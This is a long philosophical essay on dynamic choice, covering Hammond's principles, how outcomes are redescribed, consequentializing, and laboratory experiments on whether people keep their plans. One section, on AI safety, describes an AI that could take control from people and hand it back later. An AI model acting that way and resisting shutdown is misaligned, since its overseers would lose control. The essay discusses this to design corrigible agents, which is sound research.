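Moral rules can also depend on which other options are available. In Horton's collapsing building case, the judgments are that you may always do nothing, but you may save just one child only if you can't save both. Together, these judgments violate beta.

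Suppose you can save both children now, but if you wait, the floor will give way and leave only one within reach. You are allowed to do nothing, so you may refuse to save both. Once the floor has given way, you may save the child you can still reach. But you will then have saved one child when you could have saved two with the same sacrifice, which would have been wrong if you had chosen between saving both, saving one and doing nothing all at once.

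This tree has the same structure as Tree J, in which an agent refused a sweater with $5 and then took a sweater without the money. Thornley's remedy was never to choose an option worse than one already refused. That worked well for presents, but here it would require you to let the remaining child die because you had refused to save both. Surely you may still save the child, and if you did anything wrong, it was waiting. Separability gives the more plausible answer at the second choice, even though you may then violate tree-shape irrelevance. An agent that satisfies Ahmed's definition avoids the conflict by saving both at the start, but it is then no longer permitted to do nothing, which the flat menu allowed.

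### Regret and unknown chances

Regret can depend on when the agent chooses. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an urn with 80 red balls, 19 green and one blue. A safe ticket pays £1,000 if the ball drawn is green or blue, and a risky ticket pays £1,200 only if it is green. Someone who buys the risky ticket and sees the blue ball drawn may not mind much, since they had an 81% chance of getting nothing anyway.

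Now suppose they learn that the ball isn't red before they choose. They can take £1,000 for certain or a 95% chance of £1,200. If they gamble and the ball is blue, they have given up a certain £1,000, which may hurt much more. Someone who expects this could reasonably buy the risky ticket in advance but take the £1,000 if they choose later. That violates tree-shape irrelevance but not separability, since they would take a certain £1,000 over that gamble in any tree.

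People who dislike unknown chances may also have a reason to change their minds. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red has a known chance of one third, which makes it attractive to them. Once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, that chance is no longer known. It could be anywhere from one third to certainty, depending on how many balls are black.

Bradley and Stefánsson recommend that the mother stick to her original plan, but they don't recommend that here. Her toss gives the children something that she would take away if she ignored the result, whereas a plan to bet on red creates nothing of this kind. They think it is better to deny that a plan must be as good as a single bet with the same payoffs, which means giving up tree-shape irrelevance and keeping separability.

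### Which of these reasons are mistakes?

| Case | Why the path matters | What fails if outcomes include only the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the knitted sweater | what a refusal expresses | tree-shape irrelevance |
| The mother's coin | fairness of procedure | separability |
| The second-largest slice | good manners | alpha, and in a tree either tree-shape irrelevance or separability |
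| Tea and cocaine | information carried by the menu | alpha, and apparently separability |
| The neighbour's wrench | a duty about means | tree-shape irrelevance |
| The promise to leave the wrench | a duty about means | tree-shape irrelevance and separability |
| The two children in the building | a duty that depends on the other options | beta, and in the tree tree-shape irrelevance |
| The blue ball | regret | tree-shape irrelevance |

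A defender of Hammond can draw a tree that shows what the offer reveals, and then doesn't have to call the person who avoids the cocaine mistaken.

Regret is easier to criticise. The defender may call it unreasonable to regret losing a sensible bet, because the person who lost has nothing to blame themselves for. But someone who knows they will feel regret still has a reason to avoid it, just as they would avoid a headache. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, distinguishes an irrational desire from an irrational choice. If someone acts to get something they have no good reason to want, their desire is irrational but their choice is not.

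Concern about what an act expresses can rest on a factual mistake. Suppose the three presents arrive by post, and the friend will never know in which order the agent opened them. Keeping the sweater because it came out first doesn't spare her feelings, so the agent needs another reason to let the order matter. If it has none, the defender can fairly object that its choice depends on how the presents happened to be packed.

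Fairness and duties are much harder to dismiss in this way. In 1967 Peter Diamond used an example like the mother's against John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which ranks the toss and the two outright gifts equally. A utilitarian can reply that coin tosses help prevent quarrels and favouritism but have no value in themselves. That is a moral objection to the mother's values, but it doesn't show that her choices are inconsistent. Similarly, someone who thinks the agent should steal the wrench needs an argument about property.

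Verbeek goes further in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, arguing that the mother must violate either the assumption that considerations irrelevant to an agent's values shouldn't decide its choices or the assumption that only the future matters. He thinks these consequentialist assumptions leave no room for fairness, guilt, disappointment or regret, and so can't be requirements of rationality.

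If the defender objects that the mother treats the same remaining options differently before and after the toss, that only restates separability, the condition in dispute. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences*, a 1990 paper, quotes Machina's complaint that consequentialism in Hammond's sense is "essentially a dynamic version of the very separability" that Machina's agents reject. The defender needs an independent reason for the condition, such as an avoidable loss from violating it, but the mother loses nothing she wants by refusing to toss again.

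### What judgments about cases can show

People sometimes choose differently in two decision trees because the first offer caught their attention, and would be embarrassed to learn this. Such choices are poor evidence against a principle of rationality. Mongin (2019), discussing how Allais intended his paradox, argues that an experiment on such principles should record people's reflective judgments as well as their choices. An experimenter could show people both trees side by side and ask whether they stand by their choice in each. Someone who was merely distracted would probably change one of the choices, whereas the mother could explain why she won't toss again.

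Even a judgment that survives reflection doesn't refute a principle by itself. Baccelli and Mongin describe the paradoxes of decision theory as conflicts between the intuition that the choices are rational and the intuition that rationality requires the principle they violate. One can give up either. The judgment about the mother is firm enough to make separability hard to keep, at least if outcomes include only who gets the treat. The judgment about Taurek's coin is much less secure, so it is a weaker reason to reject the principle.

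The verdict also depends on how one describes the case. Schwarz thinks much of the disagreement between economists and philosophers is verbal, because economists usually let utility depend on material goods, while philosophers let it depend on everything the agent cares about. The mother is a counterexample to expected utility in the economists' sense but not in the philosophers'. Someone who values two prizes equally and yet insists on a lottery between them sounds quite sensible if we know that the prizes are the same treat for two different children, but confused if we don't.

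## Writing the path into the outcome

A defender of tree-shape irrelevance can agree that insults, unfair procedures and thefts matter, and still deny that they are counterexamples. The defender can say they seem to be counterexamples only because the outcomes are described in too little detail. A wrench plus a friend's hurt feelings is a different outcome from a wrench alone, and trees with different outcomes may call for different choices.

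Hammond builds this defence into his definitions. Each path through a tree has its own end point, and the outcome there includes everything relevant that happened along the way. Two branches that both lead to a wrench can therefore have different outcomes. Sen agreed that outcomes should cover things like violated rights, but he thought even the broadest description of an outcome could leave a gap between ranking outcomes and taking duties seriously. Hammond replies that we can close any such gap by expanding the outcome to include whatever is missing.

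He admits that this turns his principle into a tautology until someone specifies what an outcome may include. He would rather have people argue about that than about the principle. He considers replacing the word "consequence" with "assessment" for those who dislike it, but keeps "consequence" because it matches the usual language of decision theory.

### The sweater and the coin, redescribed

The agent with the friend who knits takes the wrench from Tree A but accepts the sweater in Tree B.

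1. In Tree A, where the friend invites it to take whatever is useful, the outcomes are a wrench, a sweater and a snack.
2. In Tree B, the outcomes are a sweater, a wrench with a hurt friend, and a snack with a hurt friend.
3. The agent likes a sweater less than a wrench but more than a wrench with a hurt friend. So it takes the wrench in Tree A and the sweater in Tree B, and a single ranking explains both choices.
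4. The two trees now have only the sweater in common, so tree-shape irrelevance doesn't require the same choice in both.

The agent that likes the snack best but takes the wrench after refusing the sweater no longer violates separability either. After the refusal, taking the snack involves a worse insult than taking the wrench. A fresh choice between a snack and a wrench involves no insult, so it is a different problem.

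Machina's mother needs a few more outcomes. Suppose she values them as follows.

| What happens | Utility |
|---|---|
| She gives the treat to either child without a toss | 0 |
| The winner of a single fair toss gets the treat | 1 |
| Abbie wins the toss, has to toss again and wins again | 0 |
| Abbie wins the toss, but Ben gets the treat | −1 |

Before the toss, giving the treat to either child is worth 0 and tossing the coin is worth 1, so she tosses. If Abbie wins, giving her the treat is worth 1, giving it to Ben is worth −1, and a second toss is worth −½, the average of 0 and −1. She gives Abbie the treat, so she has maximised expected utility at both steps. Preferring the toss no longer violates independence, because the toss isn't a mixture of the two outright gifts. Separability doesn't require a second toss, because the outcomes now available to her differ from those at the start.

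The toss is fair only if Ben would have got the treat on tails, so the outcome has to include what would have happened on a branch the family never reached. Perea allows for this in *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* by giving each player a "consequence structure", which lists the outcome of every combination of plans as that player sees it. In the quarrel with Barbara, including what she would have done raises the number of outcomes from four to six, because each of the two ways of leaving becomes two outcomes.

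### A utility function for any habit

If outcomes may include this much, it becomes hard to find behaviour that violates the principle. Take the agent that accepts the first item offered, and suppose it has no preference when several items arrive together. It violates tree-shape irrelevance if outcomes are just presents. Now let an outcome be a complete history h of offers and replies, and define

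u(h) = −(number of times the agent refuses an item in h).

| Tree | Ends with the sweater | Ends with the wrench | Ends with the snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (all three together) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (sweater first) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C (snack first) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| D (wrench first) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent now maximises utility in every tree. Its preferences over histories are complete and transitive, and could even be described as a strong dislike of refusing things. No two of the four trees offer the same set of histories.

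The method also works for habits that make less sense. We list what the agent would do at every choice point of every tree, then start each history's utility at 0 and subtract 1 for each move that departs from the list. However any chance events turn out, the agent gets 0 if it follows its habit and less if it doesn't. If it departs from the habit once, it still does best by returning to it. The agent that paid three cents to get back the sweater it started with maximises a function of this kind, which penalises it for declining swaps.

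Such a function is useless for predicting behaviour, because we have to know the behaviour before we can write the function down. It is equally useless for criticising behaviour. The psychologist Amos Tversky, whom Baccelli and Mongin quote, warned in 1975 that without limits on redescription the theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". Howard Raiffa had similarly complained that when regret is used to defend Allais's preferences, "no longer is zero the same as zero".

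### Preferences over histories in artificial agents

Writers on AI safety have had the same argument. Thornley disputed the claim that capable AI agents must maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah disputed the next step, from maximising utility to seeking power, in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. If utility can depend on the whole history of the universe, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

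*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's argument that maximising a utility function doesn't imply having goals in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The commenter accepts this as technically sound but thinks Shah overlooks an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals.

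In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Steven Byrnes points out that arguments from avoidable loss assume an agent cares only about where it ends up. Eliezer Yudkowsky had described a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, repeatedly returning to the one he started with. The customer is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he ends up with. But if he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, he is paying for entertainment.

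Byrnes therefore distinguishes preferences over future states, which concern how the world is after a course of action ends, from all other preferences. If an agent has only preferences over future states, we can sometimes tell from its behaviour alone that it has failed by its own standards, but we can't once we allow other kinds of preference.

Byrnes wants AI agents to have both kinds of preference, because he wants people to be able to switch an AI off. An AI that only preferred that people end up in control could take control now and hand it back much later. A preference that people remain in control rules that out, but it concerns the whole path. Byrnes sketches an AI that scores each plan on both its results and how well it fits the idea of people remaining in control. He concedes that an AI that cared only about future states would be better at bringing them about.

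A commenter pointed out that earlier formal work on shutdown had already used utilities that depend on histories. Another objected that Byrnes had not stated his idea mathematically, and doubted that it would work where those earlier attempts had failed. An agent that cares about the path can have such a preference, but someone still has to specify it exactly.

### How finely to divide outcomes

The philosopher John Broome proposes limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to mind hurting a friend, so getting a wrench and hurting a friend is a different outcome from just getting the wrench. But it is hard to see why anyone should care which present came out of a parcel first, so an agent whose choice depends on that order still violates tree-shape irrelevance.

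The rule gives the principle content again, but it requires us to judge what is worth caring about, which decision theory usually leaves to the agent. Baccelli and Mongin also find the rule ambiguous. "Rational" may mean only that the agent's preferences fit together, so that any guest who cares about manners passes. Or it may mean that the preference is justified, in which case we would have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at this particular dinner, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution.

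James Dreier raised another difficulty. Good manners might give a guest a good reason to take the second-largest slice, but a particular guest may not have that reason. If he took it out of confusion, his choices may really be inconsistent, even though a polite guest could have made the same ones.

Lara Buchak compares Broome's rule with two others. The first, drawn from Dreier's work, treats two outcomes as different whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other. The second, from Philip Pettit, treats them as different when they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that these two rules differ, and they favour the one about actual preferences, though it can be hard to apply. Dreier suggests asking the agent. A person invited to tea can easily explain that she minds the cocaine. A person with Allais's preferences is much less likely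 to think of winning nothing in one lottery as a different outcome from winning nothing in another.

Schwarz rejects all substantial limits, since he would criticise a silly desire rather than the choice that follows from it. He agrees that any behaviour fits expected utility theory on this view, and thinks it should. For any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way, and the behaviour is a good means to that goal.

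Schwarz also denies that rich outcomes are ad hoc. A theory can define an outcome in advance as a complete possible world or, following David Lewis, as a proposition detailed enough to settle everything the agent values. Then nobody has to redescribe outcomes after seeing what the agent chose. Schwarz thinks it is less obvious why a list of material goods should ever have counted as the normal description of an outcome.

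This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use Hammond's theorem against Allais. If every pattern of choice can satisfy the premises, the premises can't show that a particular pattern is irrational. A critic of Allais who accepts Schwarz's view of outcomes has to criticise what people want, rather than the pattern of their choices.

### Saving a principle by leaving it nothing to compare

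Baccelli and Mongin also object that most redescriptions save a principle only by ensuring that it never applies, and none of these rules addresses this objection. For example, the guest chooses the medium slice of cake from three but the small one when there are only small and medium. If each outcome also includes which slices the other guest may get, the menu of two is no longer a subset of the menu of three. Alpha only restricts choices when one menu contains the other, so the guest satisfies it trivially. Baccelli and Mongin would prefer a redescription under which the principle requires the guest's choice from the smaller menu, given what he takes from the larger one.

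They mention another version, which describes each slice only by its rank, and conclude that it too makes the menus impossible to compare. That seems to be a mistake, because the menu of next-to-largest and largest is contained in the menu of smallest, next-to-largest and largest. The guest takes the next-to-largest slice from both, as alpha requires. A different problem is that this version leaves out how big the slices are. A hungry guest who follows the rule might still prefer a dinner with bigger slices.

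Redescription does worse with Allais's preferences. Its defenders usually add regret to the outcome in which someone turns down a guaranteed $1 million, gambles and wins nothing. But a person prone to regret should also mind taking the million and then learning that the gamble would have paid $5 million. Baccelli and Mongin examine developed theories of regret and disappointment, and find that such a theory can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's preferences, but not both. They have more success redescribing Ellsberg's urn, where they also change the list of possible states of the world.

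Some agents may feel no regret that could be added to their outcomes. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, Thoma points out that we can imagine someone who cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences. Writing regret into this person's outcomes would make the preferences look orderly by misdescribing what the person cares about.

### Outcomes that can occur in only one tree

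Rich outcomes also cause a technical problem for Hammond, whose proofs move the same outcomes from one tree to another. Deriving a ranking requires that the agent can face any two outcomes as a pair, and deriving independence requires that the same lotteries are available whether the agent chooses before or after a coin toss. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* explains that he assumes an unrestricted domain to supply whatever tree the proofs need.

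Now suppose an outcome is "a wrench, from Tree B, after refusing the sweater". It can't appear on a flat menu, because an agent that takes a wrench from a flat menu hasn't first refused a sweater in Tree B. The agent can never choose directly between this outcome and "a snack, from Tree C", so its choices don't rank them. Trees E and F no longer offer the same lotteries either, because a sweater chosen after the toss is a different outcome from a sweater chosen before it. The agent still satisfies tree-shape irrelevance and separability, but the proofs of transitivity and independence no longer apply.

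Hammond could answer that he asks only for logically possible trees, and that a tree containing another tree's history is not possible, but then his domain has too few trees for the proofs. In the ethics part of his 1992 paper, he gives every person a separate copy of the state of society, as if two neighbours could live under different tax systems, and accepts that this may be impossible in practice. But a flat menu with a refusal in its past contradicts itself.

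In 2022 Hammond relaxed his assumptions to let the available outcomes differ between states of the world, so that "kept dry by an umbrella" can be an outcome only if it rains. He then assumes a single ranking of the outcomes from all states. This approach allows outcomes to depend on the weather but not on the decision tree, because within each state he still lets any available outcome appear at the end of any branch.

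A better solution is to describe an outcome by what matters about the path, rather than by the path itself. Getting a wrench and hurting a friend is an outcome that can result from many trees, such as a flat choice between a snack and a wrench that the friend had hoped to get. Hammond's proofs can use outcomes like this, and his principle then constrains what the agent can choose. If the agent accepts the sweater in Tree B to spare its friend's feelings, it must give the same weight to an equally serious hurt in other trees.

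This treatment is harder to apply to the mother's case, because she can't choose between "Abbie wins a fair toss" and "Ben wins a fair toss". If she chose, the toss wouldn't be fair. Her choices therefore don't settle how much each outcome is worth to her. The table gave both a utility of 1, but 3 for Abbie's win and −1 for Ben's would explain her choice to toss equally well, since the average is still 1. We would only have to lower the utility of overruling Ben's win to match.

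Buchak objects to what she calls global redescriptions, in which each outcome includes a feature of the whole lottery, as it does here. If an outcome can occur in only one lottery, there are too few comparisons to determine its utility. We can still describe the mother as maximising expected utility, but we learn very little about what she values by doing so.

### Restating duties as rankings of outcomes

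Moral philosophers have a parallel dispute. Many find it compelling that bringing about the best outcome can't be wrong, but don't want to permit theft or murder whenever the results are good enough. Some try to keep both convictions by taking a theory that includes duties and ranking outcomes so that doing one's duty always brings about the best one. This is usually called consequentializing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of that name illustrates it with the Ten Commandments. Instead of holding that lying is wrong because God forbids it, one can rank any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any in which it doesn't.

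A ranking of outcomes can easily account for the agent that takes a snack and leaves the neighbour's wrench on the windowsill. An outcome here includes everything that would be true if the agent acted, so "a wrench, stolen" can rank below "a snack". It is harder to explain why the agent shouldn't steal one wrench to stop two other people from stealing one each, since if theft is bad, two thefts should be worse than one. The usual answer is to give each person a separate ranking. The agent has a special responsibility for its own thefts, so it may rank two thefts by others above one of its own, while a bystander would not.

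People also seem free not to make large sacrifices. One theory that allows this, which the encyclopedia calls Schefflerian utilitarianism, uses two rankings. The first counts only what is good for other people. The second counts everyone, but gives the agent's own good ten times the usual weight. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both rankings.

This theory can explain Horton's judgments about the collapsing building. Suppose each rescue is worth 10 to the child and having your arms crushed is a loss of 5 to you, which the second ranking multiplies to 50.

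| Act | Good for others | Total with your own good weighted by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Save one child | 10 | −40 |
| Save both children | 20 | −30 |

Saving both is better than saving one on each ranking, so it is wrong to save only one. Doing nothing and saving both are each permissible, because each is better than the other on one ranking. If you can't save both, saving one becomes permissible. The theory judges acts entirely by their outcomes but violates beta, so a moral theory can be consequentialist in the sense used in ethics and still conflict with Hammond's principle. According to the encyclopedia, the number ten looks arbitrary and the second ranking ad hoc, and more recent theories try to do better.

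Some moral views can't take this form. For example, a ranking of finitely many outcomes can't represent the view that a person may face a choice in which every option is wrong, because at least one outcome always has nothing ranked above it. Hammond excludes such dilemmas by requiring at least one acceptable option at every choice point.

Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, argues that consequentializing undermines its own motive. In a standard example, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death. Pushing him has better effects, since one person dies instead of five. To explain why pushing is wrong, the ranking of outcomes has to count the killing itself as very bad. But Muñoz thinks the idea that producing the best outcome can't be wrong is attractive only if the whole point of acting is to produce results. Someone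 who thinks a killing is bad even when its effects are better has given up that view of action, and with it the reason for wanting a consequentialist theory.

Muñoz suggests that some acts are responses to what has already happened. The agent that promised to leave the wrench for the host's brother does so because of that past promise. A defender can reply that an act may be its own aim, as when someone runs for the sake of running, so keeping a promise produces a kept promise. Muñoz allows this broad use of "produce", but he doesn't think it explains why an act should matter apart from its effects.

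His argument applies to Hammond only in part, since Hammond admits that his principle can become a tautology. But tree-shape irrelevance loses appeal in a similar way if the outcomes themselves record the order of offers. The principle seemed reasonable when the outcomes were just a sweater, a wrench and a snack, and that reason no longer supports it once the order is part of the outcome.

In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, Hurley objects more broadly that theories centred on outcomes replace reasons to do something with reasons to bring it about that one does it. He takes an example from Derek Parfit in which a vicious gangster pays for his coffee out of self-interest. If only the outcome matters, the gangster acts as well as a virtuous customer who pays, and which reasons people should act on depends only on which reasons lead to the best results. Hurley thinks a good theory should instead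 identify the reasons for which people ought to act.

According to Muñoz, Hurley also finds an ambiguity in the idea that makes consequentialism attractive. It is hard to deny that one may always do the best action, but this doesn't imply that one may always do the action with the best outcome.

If we redescribe the outcome, we can therefore correctly predict that the agent will accept its friend's sweater but still be wrong about why. The agent may accept it out of gratitude for her work, without thinking about bringing about a world with one less refusal. This doesn't affect Hammond's theorem, which concerns only the choices an agent finds acceptable. It matters more if the redescription is supposed to explain the choice, because an agent that accepted the sweater only to avoid an awkward evening would rank the outcomes the same way.

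## Experiments on whether people's choices depend on the tree

Laboratory experiments remove most of the reasons for redescribing an outcome. The prizes are usually small sums of money, and turning down a gamble on a computer screen doesn't insult anyone. If people still choose differently when an experimenter arranges the same prizes in another tree, manners and fairness are unlikely to be the cause.

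### Deciding before the draw or after it

Many people share the preferences of the agent that took $3,000 for certain but chose the riskier ticket before a draw. In a tree, such people can't satisfy all of Hammond's conditions, so experimenters can look for the one they give up. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, divided the move from one choice to the other into four steps, with a condition for each:

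- Reduction of compound lotteries: people treat two draws in a row like a single draw with the same overall chances.
- Frame independence: choosing a ticket before the first draw is the same as stating in advance what one will do after winning it.
- Timing independence: people decide the same way in advance as they do once they have won the draw.
- Separability: people decide the same way after winning the draw as they would if there had been no draw.

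Each participant made a single choice for real money, and different groups faced different versions of the choice. This is an expensive way to collect data, but if participants make many choices and the experimenter pays for one at random, all the choices become parts of one large tree. Interpreting the answers then requires assuming some of the conditions being tested.

*Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees* (Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment with prizes of up to about $40. Of the 51 people who decided in advance, 57% chose the gamble, compared with 38% of the 50 who faced the last choice by itself, a marginally significant difference. People who decided in advance also differed significantly from those who had won the draw, so timing independence failed. Winners of the draw did not differ significantly from people who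 had never faced one, so the experiment found no evidence against separability.

These people resemble the naive or sophisticated agent in Tree G more than the resolute one. They chose the gamble when they could commit to it in advance, but were less willing to take it when they had to decide at the later point.

An earlier experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman in 1981, suggests a different failure. People who planned the second stage of a two-stage gamble preferred the sure prize, as did people who faced that stage alone. A third group was offered the same overall chances in a single stage and preferred the gamble. The planners seem to have ignored the first stage, which is a failure of reduction. Both experiments used two stages and similar methods, and nobody has a good explanation for why the 1998 planners behaved differently. *When Allais meets Ulysses* tested the same people on reduction,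 separability and dynamic consistency, and reports that failures of reduction depend heavily on how large the probabilities are.

### Separating changed plans from random answers

The 1998 design compares groups, so it can't show that any particular person would depart from a plan. Asking the same person twice raises another problem, because people often give different answers to the same question. Busemeyer and colleagues therefore measured how often this happened and used that rate as a baseline.

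Their five experiments involved 208 students at two American universities, who each earned about $8 for an hour and a half. In the longer trees, a student repeatedly chose between stopping with four cents and paying one cent to continue. Each time they continued, a spinner gave them an 84% chance of staying in, so someone who never stopped reached the last stage about half the time. In the first four experiments, students who reached the last stage chose between 50 cents and a gamble. The gamble was equally likely to pay $1.20 or to make the student do between 10 and 50 additions of two-digit numbers.

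Students faced this last choice in three ways. Sometimes they had to decide at the start, and the computer usually carried out their decision if they reached the choice. Sometimes they decided when they reached it. Sometimes they saw it with no tree before it.

The fifth experiment used sure amounts from $7 to $11 and a gamble equally likely to pay more or less than the sure amount. Students received all their money at the end, based on six randomly chosen trials, so that waiting time couldn't explain a difference in their choices.

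| Students | Chose the gamble in advance | Chose it on arrival | Chose it when it stood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, arithmetic as the penalty | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Indiana, arithmetic as the penalty | 56% | 48% | 43% |
| Indiana, money only | 61% | 50% | 44% |

The last two columns never differ significantly, but the first differs from the other two combined in every row.

In the money-only experiment, students who saw an identical question twice changed their answer 20% to 29% of the time, depending on the kind of question. They changed it 37% of the time between deciding in advance and deciding on arrival. Across all five experiments, students changed their answer between plan and arrival about 8 percentage points more often than when they saw an identical question twice. The difference was only 1 point between arrival and the same choice presented alone. So most, but not all, of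 the changes were noise. The 8-point difference fell to 5 points when students made a plan and then chose again within the same trial, presumably because they remembered their plan.

Students who disliked risk could stop early and take the four cents, which may have biased who reached the last stage. If anything, those who reached it should have been keener to gamble, yet at Indiana they gambled less than the planners. The students who saw only the last choice could not drop out, and they gambled even less.

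Busemeyer and colleagues also compared students' advance decisions with their answers when the same choice was presented on its own. Someone who satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability must answer the same way both times. Students changed their answers about 10 points more often than the baseline, roughly as expected if they followed separability but departed from their plans.

The researchers had predicted this with decision field theory, a model in which people pay more attention to consequences as they get closer to them. If the pull of a penalty grows faster than the pull of a prize, someone may plan to gamble and then switch to the sure thing. That fits the results at Indiana, where 65% of the students' changes between plan and arrival went from the gamble to the sure thing. At Purdue the figure was 48%, which the model can explain only if the two pulls grew at about the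 same rate. Because the model can fit a shift in either direction, a better test is its prediction that separability would hold, which doesn't depend on which pull grows faster.

### Does earlier luck change what people choose?

If people violate independence in the way Machina described, someone who has survived a risk should be more willing to gamble afterwards. Research on mood suggests that someone who has just been lucky may instead be less willing to gamble. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010), in *Are Bygones Bygones?*, designed an experiment to detect either effect.

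The experiment had 377 participants, recruited at the University of Nottingham. The choice was between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group faced it immediately. A second group first had to pick one of eight squares on a screen, six of which would end the task with nothing. A third group had to pick six of eight squares, one after another, and only one of the eight would end the task with nothing. People in the second and third groups had the same one in four chance of reaching the choice, but those in the third had to avoid the losing square on six picks.

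| Before the choice | People who started | People who got to choose | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 48 | 56% |
| One risk | 162 | 50 | 48% |
| Six risks | 167 | 46 | 52% |

The differences are well within chance. When participants explained their decisions, only 4 of the 144 who had made a choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

With groups this small, the experiment could easily miss a real shift of ten percentage points, but Machina's account predicts a much larger one. In hypothetical questions afterwards, the share of participants who preferred the riskier option rose from about 53% to 88% when both options became long shots. If survivors had still been taking into account the risk they had already survived, most of those who switched in the questionnaire should have gambled in the main task too. They didn't, so Machina's proposal is a poor description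 of how people behave in trees like these.

More recent work by Jared Hotaling and his colleagues seems to contradict this. For a conference poster, *Consequential Inconsistency in Dynamic Decision Making*, Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling (2024) gave 64 people 20 trees in which equivalent choices appeared after good and bad chance events. People were more willing to gamble after a bad event. MathPsych's *Planning & Dynamics* (2025), a conference session programme, describes a talk on three experiments with the same result. An undated preprint, *Gambling for redemption*, covers the same three experiments. A June 2024 conference abstract by Sztajnkrycer and Hotaling reports the opposite, that people made riskier choices after good outcomes. Since the poster, talk and preprint agree, the abstract is probably an error or an early analysis.

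Differences in design may explain much of the disagreement with the older studies. In both the 2000 and 2010 experiments, bad luck ended the task, so everyone who reached the last choice had been lucky. Both compared these lucky people with people who had no history at all, whereas Hotaling's team compared lucky people with unlucky ones. If good luck doesn't change people's choices and bad luck makes them gamble, the results are all compatible. Adding a third group to the newer experiments, which faces the same choice with nothing before it, would test this.

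The newer experiments also used sure rewards and gambles of equal expected value, so even a slight influence might have changed a choice. This explanation is weaker, because people in the older experiments were also fairly evenly divided.

Hotaling's team tested three reasons why bad luck might encourage gambling. People might believe that good luck is now due, which is the gambler's fallacy. They might still be comparing their prospects with what they had hoped for, so the sure reward feels like a loss. Or they might be trying to reach a target. For example, someone hoping for 60 points might, after a bad draw, have a choice between 40 for certain and an even chance of 60 or 20. Only the gamble can still get them to 60. According to *Gambling for redemption*, the target explanation fits most people best.

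The gambler's fallacy would be a plain mistake about probability. Having a target is harder to criticise, and someone could count "fell short of what I was hoping for" as part of the outcome. Separability would then hold again, as it did for the mother with the coin.

In a 1985 study of sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer asked people whether they would invest a last $1 million in a project that had already cost $9 million. These people tended to say yes, while people asked to invest $1 million in the same project having spent nothing before tended to say no. Busemeyer and colleagues don't count this as a violation of separability, because the first group could end up down $10 million and the second only $1 million. In their own experiments, the two choices had the same payoffs.

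### Winning, losing and playing again

Other experiments use a gamble that can be played twice. Tversky and Shafir asked people to imagine a gamble with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, then asked whether they would play again. In two experiments of this kind listed in *Brainwave Phase Stability*, 69% would play again after a win and 57% to 59% after a loss, but 35% to 38% would play again if they didn't yet know the result.

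Some of these people may be consistent, since someone who wants to play again only after a win can sensibly refuse while the result is unknown. But that reason doesn't apply to someone who would play again after either result. Learning the result first gives them two extra plans, to play only after a win or only after a loss. They don't want either plan, so removing both shouldn't change their answer.

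Rachel Barkan and Busemeyer tested this with real outcomes. Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) reanalysed one of Barkan and Busemeyer's data sets in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*. In that experiment, 100 people had to play a first gamble and could then accept or refuse an identical second one. Before the first gamble, they said what they would do after a win and after a loss. After playing it, they decided again, and often departed from their plans.

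One explanation is that planners don't really take the imagined result into account. With Tversky and Shafir's amounts, someone planning for a win may still think of the second gamble as a chance to gain $200 or lose $100. Once they have won, they think of it as ending up with $400 or $100 instead of $200, so neither result looks like a loss. Fisher and colleagues compared a model of this kind with two others. In the first, people compare the gambles one feature at a time, starting with the worst outcome. The second uses mathematics from quantum theory, so that being uncertain about the first result can itself change how likely a person is to accept the second gamble. The quantum model fitted best by a clear margin. This is evidence against the versions of the other two models that they tested, but it doesn't show whether the participants would stand by their plans or by their later decisions.

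People with real investments change their plans too. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* combines data from a brokerage with experiments. People accepted a risk intending to continue if they gained and stop if they lost, but they tended to take their gains early and keep going after losses. Accepting the first gamble makes sense as part of the original plan, because the plan offers a small chance of a large gain with limited losses, which no single gamble in the series does. More people took the risk when they could commit to the plan, so at least some of them seem to foresee that they won't follow it otherwise.

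### People who don't look ahead

Both naive and sophisticated agents consider the whole tree, but real people may not. Suppose going left leads to a choice between $10 and $0, and going right leads to a choice between $8 and $7. Anyone who looks ahead goes left and takes the $10. Someone who averages the amounts on each side compares $5 with $7.50, so they go right and get $8. They would have taken the $10 if all four amounts had been on one menu.

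In *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making*, Deng, Kellen and Hotaling (2026) used larger trees with this property, based on a design by Hey and Knoll. Fifty people made choices in 40 trees to earn points that improved their chance of winning a $200 gift card. The same underlying tree appeared several times with its branches rearranged, so that the researchers could distinguish people who didn't plan from people who planned but made mistakes.

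Suppose a share B of people look ahead, everybody else lumps the outcomes together, and each choice has a probability e of being a slip. The chance that a randomly selected person makes the forward-looking choice on the first, third and fourth occasions but not on the second is

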